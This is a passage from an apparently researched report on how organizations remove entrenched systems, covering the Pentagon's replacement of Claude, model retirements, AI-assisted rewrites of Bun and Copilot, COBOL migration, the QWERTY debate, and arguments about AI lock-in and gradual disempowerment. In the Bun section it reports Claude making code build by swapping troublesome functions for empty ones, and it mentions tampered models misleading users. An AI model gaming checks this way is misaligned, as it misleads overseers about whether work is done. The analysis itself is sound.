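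Anthropic's cooperation also helped, while Broadcom was less accommodating to its customers. Amodei said that Anthropic wanted a "smooth transition" if the talks failed and did not want to deprive troops of important tools during major combat. If Anthropic had shut off its service on 27 February, the Pentagon would have lost its only authorized model on classified networks a day before the war began. The Pentagon's plan for an orderly exit therefore relied on the supplier it had just declared a security risk.

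### The right to remove, in court

Anthropic sued on 9 March, but the case never put the Pentagon's right to stop using Claude in serious doubt. Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down the blacklisting on 27 August, six months after Trump's order (Weinger, 2026, *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*). Her ruling left the Pentagon free to reject Anthropic's terms and choose another supplier, but not to punish the company, for example by telling contractors to end unrelated business with it (Popular AI, 2026, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*).

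On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the designation, which the government had also made under a second law. The rulings therefore differed on how far the government could intervene in its contractors' business. Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and 17 former national security officials have supported the request. Even if Anthropic wins, the Pentagon will not have to use Claude again.

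For seven months, the lawsuit gave people who wanted to keep Claude a reason to delay removing it.

### A change of supplier

The case supports two opposite conclusions. Someone who thinks that AI is already hard to remove can point out that the military missed the deadline despite a direct order from the President and the defense secretary, in an organization built on obeying orders. It kept using a product that its leaders called an unacceptable risk for at least six more months, including during a war, even though it had used the product for only 15 months before the order. A commercial company under no such order might well have decided that removing the product was not worth the trouble.

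The other conclusion is that Claude was fairly easy to remove. Seven months is the shortest time any organization in these cases has taken to replace a system that much of its work depended on. The removal ran about a month late, while the IRS and the Post Office have missed their dates by years. The Pentagon replaced Claude while fighting a war, under rules that make most software changes very slow.

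The second conclusion fits the evidence better, at least for the choice of supplier. Several companies sold models that could do roughly the same work and take over the same requests. By the definitions used here, the Pentagon had some vendor lock-in but kept the practical ability to remove Claude. It needed longer than its leaders wanted, and having to stop in a day would have caused it serious trouble.

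The Pentagon's dependence on AI in general grew during the same months. *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the Pentagon added ChatGPT and Grok to GenAI.mil, alongside Google's Gemini, on 31 August. One official with access to the portal had told subordinates not to bring in any work they had not run through AI at least once. Employees under that rule will get less practice at working without AI, whichever company supplies it. Nobody at the Pentagon tried to remove AI altogether, so the case does not show whether an organization could withdraw all of its AI at once.

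Michael drew a different lesson. He said that even without the dispute, the Pentagon's reliance on a single model was a mistake, because the leading company can change from one month to the next. Having several authorized models provides the ready substitute that most organizations in the earlier cases did not want to pay for. It shortens replacement time if one company fails, refuses a request or raises its price. But the protection lasts only if staff use more than one model. If everyone in Maven builds workflows on ChatGPT alone, those workflows will need changes before they work on other models.

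Having several suppliers does less to address some of Michael's other worries. He warned that a rogue developer could tamper with a model so that it misled the military on purpose, and this could happen at any company. The change also did not completely settle the dispute over limits. After a backlash among its staff and the public, OpenAI added restrictions on surveillance similar to those Anthropic had wanted, according to Scientific American.

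The replacement was also easier because the military's use of AI was still fairly basic. Another official complained in September that GenAI.mil could not run agents, connect to other programs or work inside an email inbox. The official, who paid for Claude at home, reported doing in 20 minutes what took four hours on government systems. This is one person's impression, and it concerns the unclassified portal rather than Maven. Still, a company whose agents already handle its email, orders and accounts would have far more to rebuild than the Pentagon did.

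### When makers retire their own models

AI companies often remove their own models, usually to free up computers for newer ones. The best-known example is GPT-4o, which had been the standard model in ChatGPT for over a year. On 7 August 2025, OpenAI released GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT without notice. Many users protested. Some had built working habits around GPT-4o, and others had grown fond of its warm, chatty manner and described the change as losing a friend. Within days, OpenAI restored it for paying subscribers.

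OpenAI owned the model and could switch it off whenever it liked, but it reversed its decision to do so almost at once because customers were angry and it could cheaply keep the model running for a while. On 29 January 2026 it announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, saying that only 0.1 percent of users chose the model each day by then. That could still be hundreds of thousands of people, and some of them protested again, but this time OpenAI went ahead.

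The main change over those six months was that fewer people would notice the model's removal. New users started on the newer models, most existing users stayed with whatever ChatGPT offered them first, and OpenAI gave the newer models adjustable personalities. The Pentagon ordered its users to stop using Claude by a fixed date, and some of them spent the time building new things with it. OpenAI let the number of users fall before removing the model, which is slower but meets less resistance. That approach would not suit an organization that believes a system is dangerous.

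Businesses that build a model into their own software normally get more warning than the 15 days that ChatGPT's users had. Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice before it retires a public model. It announced the retirement of Claude 3 Opus on 30 June 2025 and shut it off on 5 January 2026, about six months later. OpenAI gave developers three months to stop using a preview version of GPT-4.5. These customers have two to six months to replace a model, which took the Pentagon seven. Their switch is easier because the new model usually comes from the same company through the same connection and needs no security clearance.

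Companies that reach a model over the internet have no say in when it is retired, and because they have no copy, they all lose it on the same day. Tesco, by contrast, can keep running its old VMware software while it moves away, though at some risk, because the software is on its own servers. Customers can also keep *open-weight* models for as long as they like, because the makers publish the files needed to run them, but they have to supply the computers and engineers.

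### What it costs to change models

Nobody seems to have added up what customers spend on these changes. An engineer runs the old and new models on the same test cases, compares the answers, rewrites the prompts that no longer work and checks every program that reads the output. Small differences between models can cause large failures. In 2023 researchers at Stanford and Berkeley compared two versions of GPT-4, released three months apart, on 50 programming problems. The share of answers that ran without editing fell from 52 percent to 10 percent, largely because the later version put formatting marks around its code. A program that expected bare code would have failed on most of the answers, even though the code was not necessarily worse.

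Suppose a company uses a model for 40 automated tasks, and an engineer needs three days to test and adjust each one. Changing models would take 120 days of work, about half of one engineer's year. If the supplier retires its models every year, the company has to repeat this work every year. This is a real burden, but it is small and predictable compared with what banks and tax agencies face after 40 years without changing systems.

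Frequent retirement may even prevent some entrenchment. A company that has changed models three years in a row has to keep a list of its automated tasks, test cases for each, and someone who can run them. The energy company with the old emissions software had little documentation and had to rely on what its staff remembered. Changing models every year keeps a rarely needed skill in use, somewhat like the short daily turn at the controls that Bainbridge suggested for operators. But the skill the company practices is moving from one model to another, and its staff may go years without doing any of the 40 tasks themselves.

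## Using AI to rewrite legacy software

Many of the old systems in the earlier cases stayed in use partly because writing new ones was expensive. AI models now write code quickly and cheaply, so those cases may overstate how long an organization has to keep a system it wants to leave. In 2000 the programmer Joel Spolsky called rewriting a product from scratch "the single worst strategic mistake that any software company can make". *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026) quotes him and argues that AI has changed the case for rewriting. The social network X, for example, rebuilt its whole web app in under six months with the help of AI agents.

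### How a conversion works

An AI model starts by reading the old code and recording which programs call each other and which files they use. It then works out the rules the code follows. For the imaginary bank whose 3,000 inherited savers receive their interest every March, the model would find the lines that treat those accounts differently and describe them in plain English. This works better than asking the staff, since staff at the energy company barely agreed on what their old emissions software did. But the code seldom records why a rule exists, so someone at the bank still has to decide whether to keep it.

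Next the model writes the new code, usually in small pieces. IBM's tool for mainframe programs works this way, according to *Quality Evaluation of COBOL to Java Code Transformation* (2025). A developer asks the tool to translate one paragraph, a named block of COBOL instructions, into Java. The developer can also leave parts of the system in COBOL. A freer translation is easier to maintain than a literal one, which keeps the original's awkward structure, but it is harder to check against the original.

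Engineers check the new program by giving it the same inputs as the old one and comparing the outputs. Small differences between languages can make the outputs differ. COBOL drops extra digits unless the programmer specifies rounding, so interest of $1.239 becomes $1.23. A new program that rounds would pay $1.24, and an extra cent on each of 5 million accounts comes to $50,000.

Tests cover only the inputs that somebody tries, so some researchers use formal methods, which can cover every possible input. In *IRONPROOF* (2026), a language model translates COBOL into Python, and a program called a solver then searches for any input on which the two versions would differ. If the solver proves that none exists, the versions match for everything the check covers. The system's evaluator has a financial interest in it. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger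 scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. Proofs like these used to take experts years. They show that code is safe in certain ways, not that a new program behaves like an old one, but they suggest that checking software may become easier along with writing it.

### Bun and GitHub's Copilot

Bun is a program that runs software written in JavaScript, and it has more than 22 million downloads a month. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, wrote it in the language Zig, and his team kept having to fix mistakes that caused crashes and memory leaks. Another language, Rust, catches many such mistakes before a program can run. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how he used Claude to move the whole program to Rust in May 2026.

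| | Bun | GitHub's Copilot software |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 535,496 lines of Zig replaced | More than 800,000 lines of Rust written |
| Time | 11 days | About 14.5 weeks |
| Price of the AI | About $165,000 | About $120,000 |
| People | One engineer supervising | One engineer for about three weeks in total, with a team behind him |
| Estimate without AI | Three engineers for a year | A whole team for one to two years |
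| Checking | Existing tests, AI reviewers, some human reading | Automated tests and human review |

Sumner asked for a literal translation. He spent about three hours working out with Claude how each pattern in the Zig code should look in Rust, and Claude turned the discussion into a written guide. After a trial on three files, dozens of copies of Claude worked through all 1,448. For each piece, one copy wrote the code and two others checked it for mistakes. None of the code worked at first. At one point Claude made parts of it build by replacing troublesome functions with empty ones, so Sumner told the reviewing copies to reject such workarounds. Claude then ran Bun's existing tests and fixed the failures until every test passed, without skipping or deleting any.

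Sumner merged the new code into the main version at the end of the 11 days. The team then did 11 rounds of security review. By 8 July it had released the Rust version only for early testing, although Anthropic's Claude Code had been running on it since June. Sumner works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, so he had reason to present the project well. But the code is public, and he also lists what went wrong.

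Claude's rewrite of Bun from Zig to Rust introduced 19 known faults, all since fixed. One was a temporary number that Claude left in place, which cut the number of long file names Bun could handle from 8.4 million to about 270,000. The tests made more than a million checks without catching this, and real projects hit the new limit. Another fault came from an instruction that looks almost the same in both languages. Zig always runs it, but Rust omits it from release builds, so the released version skipped a necessary step.

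GitHub used AI to rewrite the software that runs its Copilot agent, which carries out programming tasks for users. Toub (2026), the Microsoft engineer who led the project, judges in *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot* that GitHub could not have afforded a rewrite of this size before AI agents. The team replaced one component at a time, with old and new code working together, and kept releasing new versions during the rewrite. InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026) reports 128 separate sets of changes. GitHub therefore avoided the single switchover that went so badly at TSB. Microsoft has since done something similar with Copilot Cowork, moving its core from Python to Rust while people were using it, according to Jaloza's *Lessons from building Copilot Cowork* (2026).

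Sumner's case shows how entrenchment can end when replacing a system takes less time and money. He would never have stopped other work on Bun for a year to rewrite it, and he says that until very recently, choosing a language for such a project was a one-way decision. His realistic alternative was to keep Zig and continue fixing the same kinds of bugs. The rewrite became worthwhile when it could be done in 11 days for $165,000.

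### Why these programs were easier to convert

Both teams knew their programs well. Sumner had written the first version of Bun five years earlier and could recognize a bad translation. He also had tests written in a third language, TypeScript, which worked on both the Zig and Rust versions. Few owners of 40-year-old software have someone who knows it that well or tests that would work on both the old and new versions, and any tests a bank has may cover only recent changes.

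Mistakes were also easier to undo. Bun does not store customer accounts, which make rollback hard for a bank, so a developer who finds a fault can reinstall the previous version.

In *Migrating Legacy Like a North Star Engineer*, the software researcher Arie van Deursen responded to a Microsoft job advertisement that set a goal of one engineer converting a million lines of code in one month. He called it "dangerously naive" to suggest that a few engineers with AI could modernize millions of lines within months. Sumner has since exceeded the advertised rate, working for 11 days at a pace equal to nearly 1.5 million lines a month. The warning still applies to old systems without good tests, where writing code faster does little to shorten the time needed to check it.

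The .NET runtime, which has millions of lines of code and supports many other programs, may be a better guide to large, mature software. Microsoft began trying a Copilot agent on it in May 2025. Over ten months the agent proposed 878 changes and the team accepted 535. According to the summary on daily.dev, the agent succeeded 85 percent of the time at cleaning up and removing code but only 55 percent of the time at making it faster, and reviewing code replaced writing it as the bottleneck. The models available then were weaker than those of late 2026, so the success rates are probably out of date.

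The team also found that tests written by AI may treat wrong behavior as correct, so the source of the tests matters in a conversion. A test that records what the old program did is useful even if the old program was wrong, because the owner can then decide whether to copy the mistake. If the model writes a test by reading its own new code, the test will pass whether or not the translation is right.

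### The evidence on COBOL

*Advancing coding in low‑resource programming languages* presents OpenAI's test of whether models can translate existing COBOL programs into another language without changing what the programs do. Smith (2026), in *OpenAI Puts COBOL Migration to the Test*, reports that OpenAI's newest models mostly pass. OpenAI gives familiar reasons why real migrations are harder, including rules that are recorded only in the code. Smith argues that translation is only half the challenge, and that preserving the business rules, the exact arithmetic and the program's behavior in daily use is the harder half.

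Researchers have only recently begun to develop good measures of how well AI can rewrite legacy software. *COBOL-Coder* (2026) introduced 143 matched pairs of COBOL and Java programs, because an earlier benchmark contained no COBOL programs for a model to translate. These pairs can show whether a model understands COBOL. But even if a model translated each of a bank's programs correctly, the nightly batch run could still fail.

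Companies' plans go much further than their results. Cisco, which makes network equipment, has given one engineer an unlimited AI budget to replace nearly all its legacy code within two years, according to PYMNTS's *2 Engineers, Unlimited Tokens and Cisco’s 98% Rewrite* (2026). Nobody will know until 2028 whether that worked. No bank seems to have published an account of an AI-assisted ledger conversion as detailed as Sumner's account of Bun. The closest of the earlier cases is the US tax agency's master file, which programmers have partly converted with some help from AI.

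Bankers were cautious about AI in early 2026. Crisil Coalition Greenwich interviewed 15 technologists, some of whom had not yet considered AI for core banking. Others saw benefits but did not expect AI to change where their systems ran. Only about a quarter of the banks were replacing their whole core. The interviews ended in February, three months before the Bun rewrite, so some interviewees may have changed their minds.

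### Which exit costs fall

If AI use cost about 31 cents per old line, as it did for Bun, converting 50 million lines of COBOL would cost around $15 million. Commonwealth Bank spent A$1.1 billion on its first replacement, even though it bought much of the software from SAP. Most of the cost of leaving a legacy system must therefore come from work other than writing code.

| Part of the exit cost | What AI changes |
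|---|---|
| Reading old code and finding its rules | Much cheaper, but staff still decide which rules to keep |
| Writing new code | Much cheaper |
| Testing | Cheaper to write and run tests, but people still have to explain differences |
| Moving live data | Conversion programs are cheaper, but the bank still has to reconcile the records |
| Certification | Better evidence is possible, but the regulator still takes time |
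| Coordination with outside parties | Little |
| Liability | Nothing |
| The switchover | Little |

San Francisco's $700 million budget for new train controls includes $264 million for the supplier and the integration of networks and systems. Even if AI supplied all of that for free, which is impossible because it includes physical equipment, the agency would still need $436 million for installation, testing, training, management and reserves. A bank has no cables to lay, so software should make up a larger share of its budget.

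The effect on payback depends on the size of that share. In the invented example from the start of this report, leaving in year 15 cost 300 million in certain spending, plus 50 million for the risk of failure. Suppose that reading, writing and testing code made up half of the certain spending and AI did this work for a tenth of the price. The total would fall from 350 million to 215 million. With a yearly saving of 5 million, payback would drop from 70 years to 43, and the organization would still stay. With a yearly saving of 20 million, it would drop from 17.5 years to just under 11, which some boards would accept. AI would therefore mainly help organizations that were already close to leaving.

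Cheaper code might also reduce the risk of failure, because a team could afford more rehearsals and tests. But cheaper code would not have prevented TSB's failure, which started in the data centers, not in the conversion of its records.

Liability also stays with the organization and its managers, as the fine on TSB's former chief information officer showed. To justify approving a new ledger, a manager would probably need much better evidence than an AI model's report that it matches the old one.

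AI can help a little with coordination. Fifth Third, an American bank, uses it to track the integration of Comerica, which it bought in February 2026. *Fifth Third says it's using AI to track Comerica conversion* (Place, 2026) reports that the tools read employees' conversations on Slack and Microsoft Teams. This may reveal a delay sooner, but it cannot make another company finish its part of the work.

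### AI that helps to keep the old system

Companies also sell AI to banks as a way to avoid replacing their old core systems. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Hands Banks a Shortcut Around Billion-Dollar Core Rewrites* (2026) describes an employee who reads a balance from a decades-old terminal and types it into a newer web form. An AI agent that did this copying would save the bank the employee's time and the cost of connecting the two systems. PYMNTS's *AI Expands Banks’ Options for Modernizing Legacy Cores* (2026) describes AI as a new way to connect old cores to the applications that banks build on top of them.

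If AI makes an old core cheaper to maintain and connect, replacing it saves less each year, which weakens the case for leaving. A model that can read COBOL also makes it less urgent to replace retiring programmers. If exit cost fell by 40 percent and the yearly saving fell by half, payback would take longer. A bank might then have good reasons to keep its mainframe for another 20 years, and if it ever left, it would also have to rebuild the AI agents it had added.

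### Code that the staff have not read

An organization that uses AI to replace an old system can also come to rely on that AI. Jovanović (2026), in *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration*, notes that no human read all 800,000 lines of GitHub's new code. Sumner read much of Bun's new code alongside the old but relied on AI reviewers for the rest. When they missed something, he preferred to fix the process that produced the code rather than the code itself. This works as long as the team has a model capable of rerunning the process.

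The problem is smaller for Bun because its translation was literal, so anyone who understood the Zig version can follow the Rust one. At a bank whose programmers have retired, nobody understands the original. A literal conversion to Java would let far more people read the bank's code, but it would keep the same unexplained exceptions, and a later team would still have to work out what they were for. A freer conversion would read better but could leave the bank with rules that no employee had approved.

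Such a bank would depend less on one supplier than before, since several companies' models can read Java. It could protect itself further by keeping the tests. Bun's tests do not depend on the language Bun is written in, so Sumner could throw away the whole program and still know what its replacement had to do. A bank that pays for a conversion could likewise ask for a large set of real inputs with the correct outputs, which its own staff have reviewed. Any later team could use this set to check another rewrite.

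## What the cases share and where they differ

Cheaper code lowers one part of the cost of leaving a legacy system, but other parts mattered more in most of the seven removal cases. In the table below, San Francisco's train controls represent industrial control systems, and the smaller American telephone companies represent the Huawei removals. "Unknown" means nobody seems to have published an answer.

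| System | Who held the right | Who wanted removal | Tolerable outage | Replacement time | Substitutes | Manual fallback | Cost | Outcome by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TSB's banking platform | TSB | TSB and its owner | 24 hours | About 28 months | Owner's platform, adapted for Britain | Weak | £478 million net | Left in 2018, with a failed launch |
| US tax master file | IRS | IRS | Unknown | 19 years if it meets the 2028 target | None on sale | None practical | $2 billion by September 2024 | Still in use |
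| Horizon | Post Office | Post Office and Fujitsu | Unknown | 2 to 3 years for the operator, into the 2030s for the software | Other operators; software that needs customizing | Unknown | £410 million estimated for the two main contracts | Still in use, operator changing |
| VMware | Its customers | Customers facing higher prices | Unknown | About 1 year (Anexia) to several (AT&T's estimate) | Several | Unknown | $40–50 million (AT&T's estimate) | Some have left, most of the largest have not |
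| San Francisco train controls | Transit agency | Transit agency | Unknown | About 10 years | On sale, adapted to the site | Driving by sight, with fewer trains | $700 million | Still in use |
| Huawei equipment, small US operators | Operators, under government orders | US government | Unknown | Over 4 years for many | Ericsson, Nokia, Samsung | Unknown | $4.98 billion in approved estimates | 53 of 126 applications complete by June |
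| Claude at the Pentagon | Pentagon | President and defense secretary | Unknown | About 7 months | Several rival models | Slower work by hand in some offices | Unknown | Use ended by October |

In every case, somebody had the authority to stop using the system and never lost that authority. Planned dates slipped in six of the seven cases, by about a month at the Pentagon and by 11 years for one stage of the IRS project. VMware's customers are the exception, but only because few have announced a date and Tesco's, the end of 2027, has not arrived.

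Every owner went on keeping accounts, collecting tax or running trains, so each had to pay for a substitute as well as for removing the old system.

Only TSB's tolerable outage is public. The other owners may have set one privately, since NIST's guidance tells federal agencies to do so, but outsiders can only guess how badly those systems would fail the outage test.

### Why some exits were faster

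The Pentagon replaced Claude in about seven months, and Anexia moved off VMware in little more than a year. Both could use existing substitutes. The Pentagon had not approved any of its substitutes for classified work when the order came, so it spent part of the seven months on security checks that it could have done earlier. TSB also had a substitute but did not test it fully, and spent the rest of 2018 on repairs.

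A system's connections also affect how quickly an organization can leave it. The IRS has been slow to replace its master file partly because nearly all its applications depend on that file, while Claude's connections are simple text that a rival model could take over.

Railways are an older example. *Path Dependence*, an encyclopedia entry on how early choices limit later ones, explains that trains run onto other companies' lines, so a railway rarely changes its track width unless its neighbors do too. A shared standard can therefore speed up an exit if the substitute already follows it, but slow it down if every neighbor has to change at once.

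Money helps less than one might expect. The US government's Technology Modernization Fund pays agencies to replace old technology, and GAO auditors examined the 24 projects that were supposed to save money. According to Nextgov's *The Technology Modernization Fund has saved little* (2026), agencies had completed six by June 2025, and only two of those had met their savings targets or were on track to. The Department of Agriculture's network project accounted for more than half of the expected savings, about $579 million, but had saved $4 million.

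Removal orders work faster when a replacement is available. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Designated Supply Chain Risk, Loses US Work in AI Feud* (2026) reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Anthropic to hand its services over to another provider, and that several rivals were able to take them. Seven cases cannot show which of these advantages mattered most, because the Pentagon had nearly all of them at once: a presidential order, eager rivals, simple connections and only 15 months of use.

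### How typical the cases are

The seven cases show how removal can go wrong but not how often it does, because journalists, auditors or judges had reason to write about each of them. A company that quietly retires its old payroll software in a weekend does not get written about.

To learn how often organizations modernize entrenched systems, someone would have to list a set of systems in advance and follow all of them. GAO's 2019 list of ten federal systems comes close. Three have since been modernized, which FedScoop reports were those of the Small Business Administration, the Office of Personnel Management and the Department of Defense. But the ten were the worst cases, and the other seven projects are unfinished, not necessarily failed. The sample is also so small that, even if GAO had drawn it at random, three completions would be consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 7 to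 65 percent.

Some research has the opposite bias. *Case Studies* (2014) looked for what helps companies move old software to a design made of separate services by studying five companies that had already done it. All five mentioned three factors: whether the old system was suitable for migration, the migration strategy, and the rules for managing the new services. Because the study included no failures, it can't show whether companies that gave up had the same three factors.

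The most famous failure rate for software projects comes from the 1994 *Chaos Report* by the Standish Group, a consulting firm. The report classed only 16.2 percent of projects as successful, 52.7 percent as "challenged" and 31.1 percent as cancelled. In large companies the success rate was 9 percent. The software engineer Robert Glass pointed out in *Communications of the ACM* that, by the firm's own description, its survey asked executives "to share failure stories", which would bias the results toward failure.

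Standish's definitions are also a problem. In *The Rise and Fall of the Chaos Report Figures*, Laurenz Eveleens and Chris Verhoef object that Standish judged success only by how well a project matched its original estimates of cost, time and features. Commonwealth Bank's replacement of its core system worked, but it would probably count as "challenged" because it ran late and over budget. The Pentagon's removal of Claude would not count as "successful" either. Eveleens and Verhoef add that managers can pad their estimates to score better.

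Studies of AI coding tools offer a newer kind of completion rate. In *Legacy System Modernization with Coding Agents* (2026), an AI agent failed to migrate 100 of 331 instructions. In 42 of those failures, it missed a neighboring part of the program. In one case, it reproduced a feature but left out the old code's rules for checking what users typed into a form. This rate is useful for measuring how hard it is to copy a program's behavior, but it doesn't measure how many organizations end up switching off the original.

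There seems to be no good estimate of how often organizations succeed in removing ordinary systems. The rate is probably higher than these seven cases suggest, because nobody records the easy removals.

### The QWERTY dispute

An organization that has kept a system for decades may have been right to do so. Economists have argued about a similar question for 40 years, using the typewriter keyboard as their main example.

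*Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (David, 1985) describes how a bad choice of keyboard layout lasted. In the early 1870s Christopher Sholes rearranged the keys of his typewriter because the metal arms that carried the letters kept jamming. Later machines avoided the problem, and some came with a more sensible layout, but by then typists had begun to learn touch typing on QWERTY. Offices bought QWERTY machines because typists knew the layout, which gave more typists a reason to learn it. Retraining typists was also expensive, while makers could change a keyboard cheaply, so makers adapted the machines to the typists.

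David described the process with an urn that holds one red ball and one blue. Somebody draws a ball at random, puts it back and adds another of the same color. If the first draw is red, the chance of red on the next draw rises from a half to two-thirds, and after a second red it is three-quarters. In this version the final mix can be anything. But if each draw strengthens its color more than proportionally, one color's share approaches 100 percent, and nobody can know at the start which color it will be. David concluded that the industry had standardized too early on "the wrong system". He cited US Navy experiments in the 1940s in which retraining typists on August Dvorak's rival keyboard layout paid for itself within ten days.

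In *The Fable of the Keys*, the economists Liebowitz and Margolis found virtually no evidence that Dvorak's layout was better than QWERTY. The ergonomic studies they relied on found it about 2 to 6 percent faster. If retraining took 100 hours and made a typist 4 percent faster, the typist would need 2,500 hours of typing to make up the time, which is more than a year of full-time work. On those figures, most typists would be sensible to stay with QWERTY.

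More recent research also supports QWERTY's original design. Galbraith and Kay (2025), in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, report a test using a Mark Twain book of about 145,000 words. Typing it on an early machine would have used neighboring metal arms in succession 146 times with QWERTY and 2,358 times with Dvorak's layout. Sholes had separated letters that often occur together. Galbraith and Kay also searched about 600 letters and other papers from the inventors' circle and found hardly any mention of the layout, perhaps because the inventors kept it secret. Researchers worked out how the layout prevented jams only in 2013, long after jams had stopped mattering. Engineers who inherit old COBOL programs often have the same difficulty working out the reasons for a design.

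Liebowitz and Margolis later turned their criticism into a general test in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, which separates three situations in which an early choice limits later ones. In the first, the choice turned out fine. In the second, it looks bad now, but nobody could have known better at the time. In the third, people knew of a better and affordable option and still failed to take it. They consider only the third real waste. They also point out that a firm will sensibly keep an inferior machine as long as running it costs less than buying and running a better one.

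By that test, several of these owners made no mistake. Most rural telephone companies could not have foreseen an order to remove Huawei's equipment, and AT&T could not have known years ahead that Broadcom would buy VMware. The Post Office is harder to excuse, because after the 2019 judgment it knew it had to replace Horizon, and Fujitsu was willing to leave. The IRS falls somewhere in between, because it had a better option, but one that required consistency that neither Congress nor successive administrations provided.

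In *Path Dependence and the Quest for Historical Economics*, David wrote that this classification is of limited use for studying history and misleading for policy. He also argued that a process can depend on its history without any market failure. This concedes part of his critics' case, namely that a system's age does not prove that keeping it is wasteful.

Two things limit how far the critics' argument applies to organizations. Typists had to coordinate with thousands of strangers, but a bank or a tax agency can decide alone, so it has less excuse for keeping a worse system. However, its decision-makers may not suffer the consequences of keeping it. Subpostmasters went to prison because of Horizon's errors, and a commissioner who postpones replacing the master file will probably have left before it breaks. Liebowitz and Margolis themselves count benefits to society as a whole, so a decision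 can make sense for the managers and still fail their test.

### Could not leave, or chose not to pay

An owner who keeps an unwanted system may be unable to remove it or may have decided that removing it isn't worthwhile. Nationwide, which renewed its VMware contract, seems to have decided the product was worth paying for. The small telephone companies seem to have made the same decision about Huawei before the government intervened, since they had little to gain by leaving at Huawei's prices.

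In the autumn of 2024, AT&T had estimated that leaving VMware would pay off quickly, but it had only weeks of support left and needed years to move. The Post Office could not have replaced Fujitsu by January 2023 at any price it could afford, although it probably could have if it had started three years earlier. TSB, the IRS and San Francisco's transit agency were all able to leave their systems, or still are, given years to do it. The Pentagon needed months to replace Claude, and losing it overnight would have seriously harmed its work.

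The same owner can therefore give either answer, depending on how much time it has. "Not worth it" is a judgment about money, and it changes when keeping the system becomes more dangerous. An emergency can make removal worthwhile within a day, but it does not make a substitute available any sooner.

The invented organization introduced at the start would save 5 million a year by leaving its system but would spend 350 million to do it, so it sensibly stays. If somebody then found a flaw that cost it 2 million a day, and shutting the system down would cost even more, leaving would pay for itself in 175 days. But if the replacement took three years to build, the organization would lose about 2.2 billion before the replacement was ready.

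If the chance of such a flaw is 1 percent a year, the expected loss is about 22 million a year. The organization could justify spending up to that amount each year to keep a tested substitute ready, which is more than four times what it would save by switching. So even when an organization is right to keep the old system, having no replacement ready can be a mistake.

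## How far the cases predict entrenchment of AI

An organization can pay to keep a tested substitute for its accounting system because somebody knows how to build one. Some researchers expect organizations to depend on AI in ways that leave them with nothing to switch to. Put into steps, the reasoning runs roughly as follows:

1. An organization gives an AI system access to its data, its software and perhaps its money, and may withdraw that access whenever it likes.
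2. The organization's daily work comes to depend on the system.
3. Withdrawing the access then costs more than the organization is willing to lose.
4. Access that nobody will withdraw works like lasting possession, so the AI in practice keeps what people only lent it.

Steps 1 to 3 describe the entrenchment that banks and tax agencies already know. Step 4 adds that the AI itself gains from it.

### Who argues something like this

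*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) makes the broadest version of the case. It argues that economies and governments have served people fairly well partly because they needed people's work. A government that depends on taxes has a reason to educate its citizens and keep their goodwill, while one that depends on oil money can listen to them less. If AI does most of the work, that reason weakens. Companies that insist on close human oversight lose business to companies that don't, and employers stop training people for jobs they expect AI to take over. The paper calls the resulting loss of human influence "effectively irreversible". It applies steps 2 and 3 to a whole society but doesn't need step 4, because its argument doesn't require an AI to seize power or want it.

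In *Position*, a paper for the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, Kim, Lee and colleagues warn of "AI lock-in", meaning reliance that erodes people's skills and leaves them exposed when AI becomes unavailable or somebody tampers with it. They think it has already begun, and that service failures or conflicts between countries could make it much worse. They mainly fear losing the AI, whereas the four steps concern being unable to get rid of it, but reliance causes both problems. A hospital that cannot work without its AI has no good response if the supplier fails or if the hospital stops trusting the supplier.

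*When Digitalization Transforms Itself* (2026) describes a more technical version, "software production lock-in", in which a company depends on particular AI models and the tools around them to produce its software. A bank that used AI to move off its mainframe could end up in this position.

### Whether organizations can withdraw the access

Step 1 holds for most AI that organizations rent over the internet. An administrator can cancel an access key in minutes, and nobody seriously doubted the Pentagon's right to stop using Claude.

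Organizations have less control when employees use AI on their own. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025), from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that expects very fast progress, cites a study in which 76 percent of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and adds that this mostly bypassed the hospitals. Where hospitals did not provide the access, they cannot withdraw it. They can block the website on their own computers, but doctors can still use it on their phones.

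### How fast work comes to depend on AI

The best-known case against rapid dependence is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They distinguish between improving AI methods, building products with them, and adopting those products, which happen at different speeds. Because adoption is slow, they expect large economic and social effects to take decades. They expect people and organizations to keep control during that time, and more and more of people's work to consist of controlling AI.

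Narayanan and Kapoor support this with evidence that the AI Futures Project quotes in its reply. They had earlier collected about 50 uses of software that predicts how individuals will behave, such as whether a defendant will offend again, and most of these used simple statistical methods that were decades old. They also cite a survey in which 40 percent of American adults had used generative AI by August 2024, but that use took up between 0.5 and 3.5 percent of working hours.

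The AI Futures Project answers that these examples come from the most cautious users, while the most aggressive users will set the pace. Language models are so general that people can start using them without a purchasing decision or a training course. In a 2024 study it cites, the share of legal professionals using AI rose from 19 to 79 percent in a year. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply on an internet forum, accepts that the effects may arrive slowly at first but denies that this makes AI continuous with earlier technologies.

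Both sides can be right about adoption, because people can start using AI quickly without depending on it. A lawyer who asks a chatbot to check a contract has adopted AI but could stop the same day. A firm comes to depend on AI when it reorganizes a job around it and moves or dismisses the people who used to do that job, which Narayanan and Kapoor argue happens slowly. The adoption figures therefore overstate how hard AI was to remove when researchers collected the data.

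However, slow adoption offers limited reassurance, because the approvals, retraining and coordination that delay a new system also delay its removal. An organization that takes 15 years to build AI into its core work may take as long to remove it. In a guide to their essay in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of air traffic control, which has changed slowly and still runs on mid-20th-century technology, although the disadvantages of not modernizing have become obvious.

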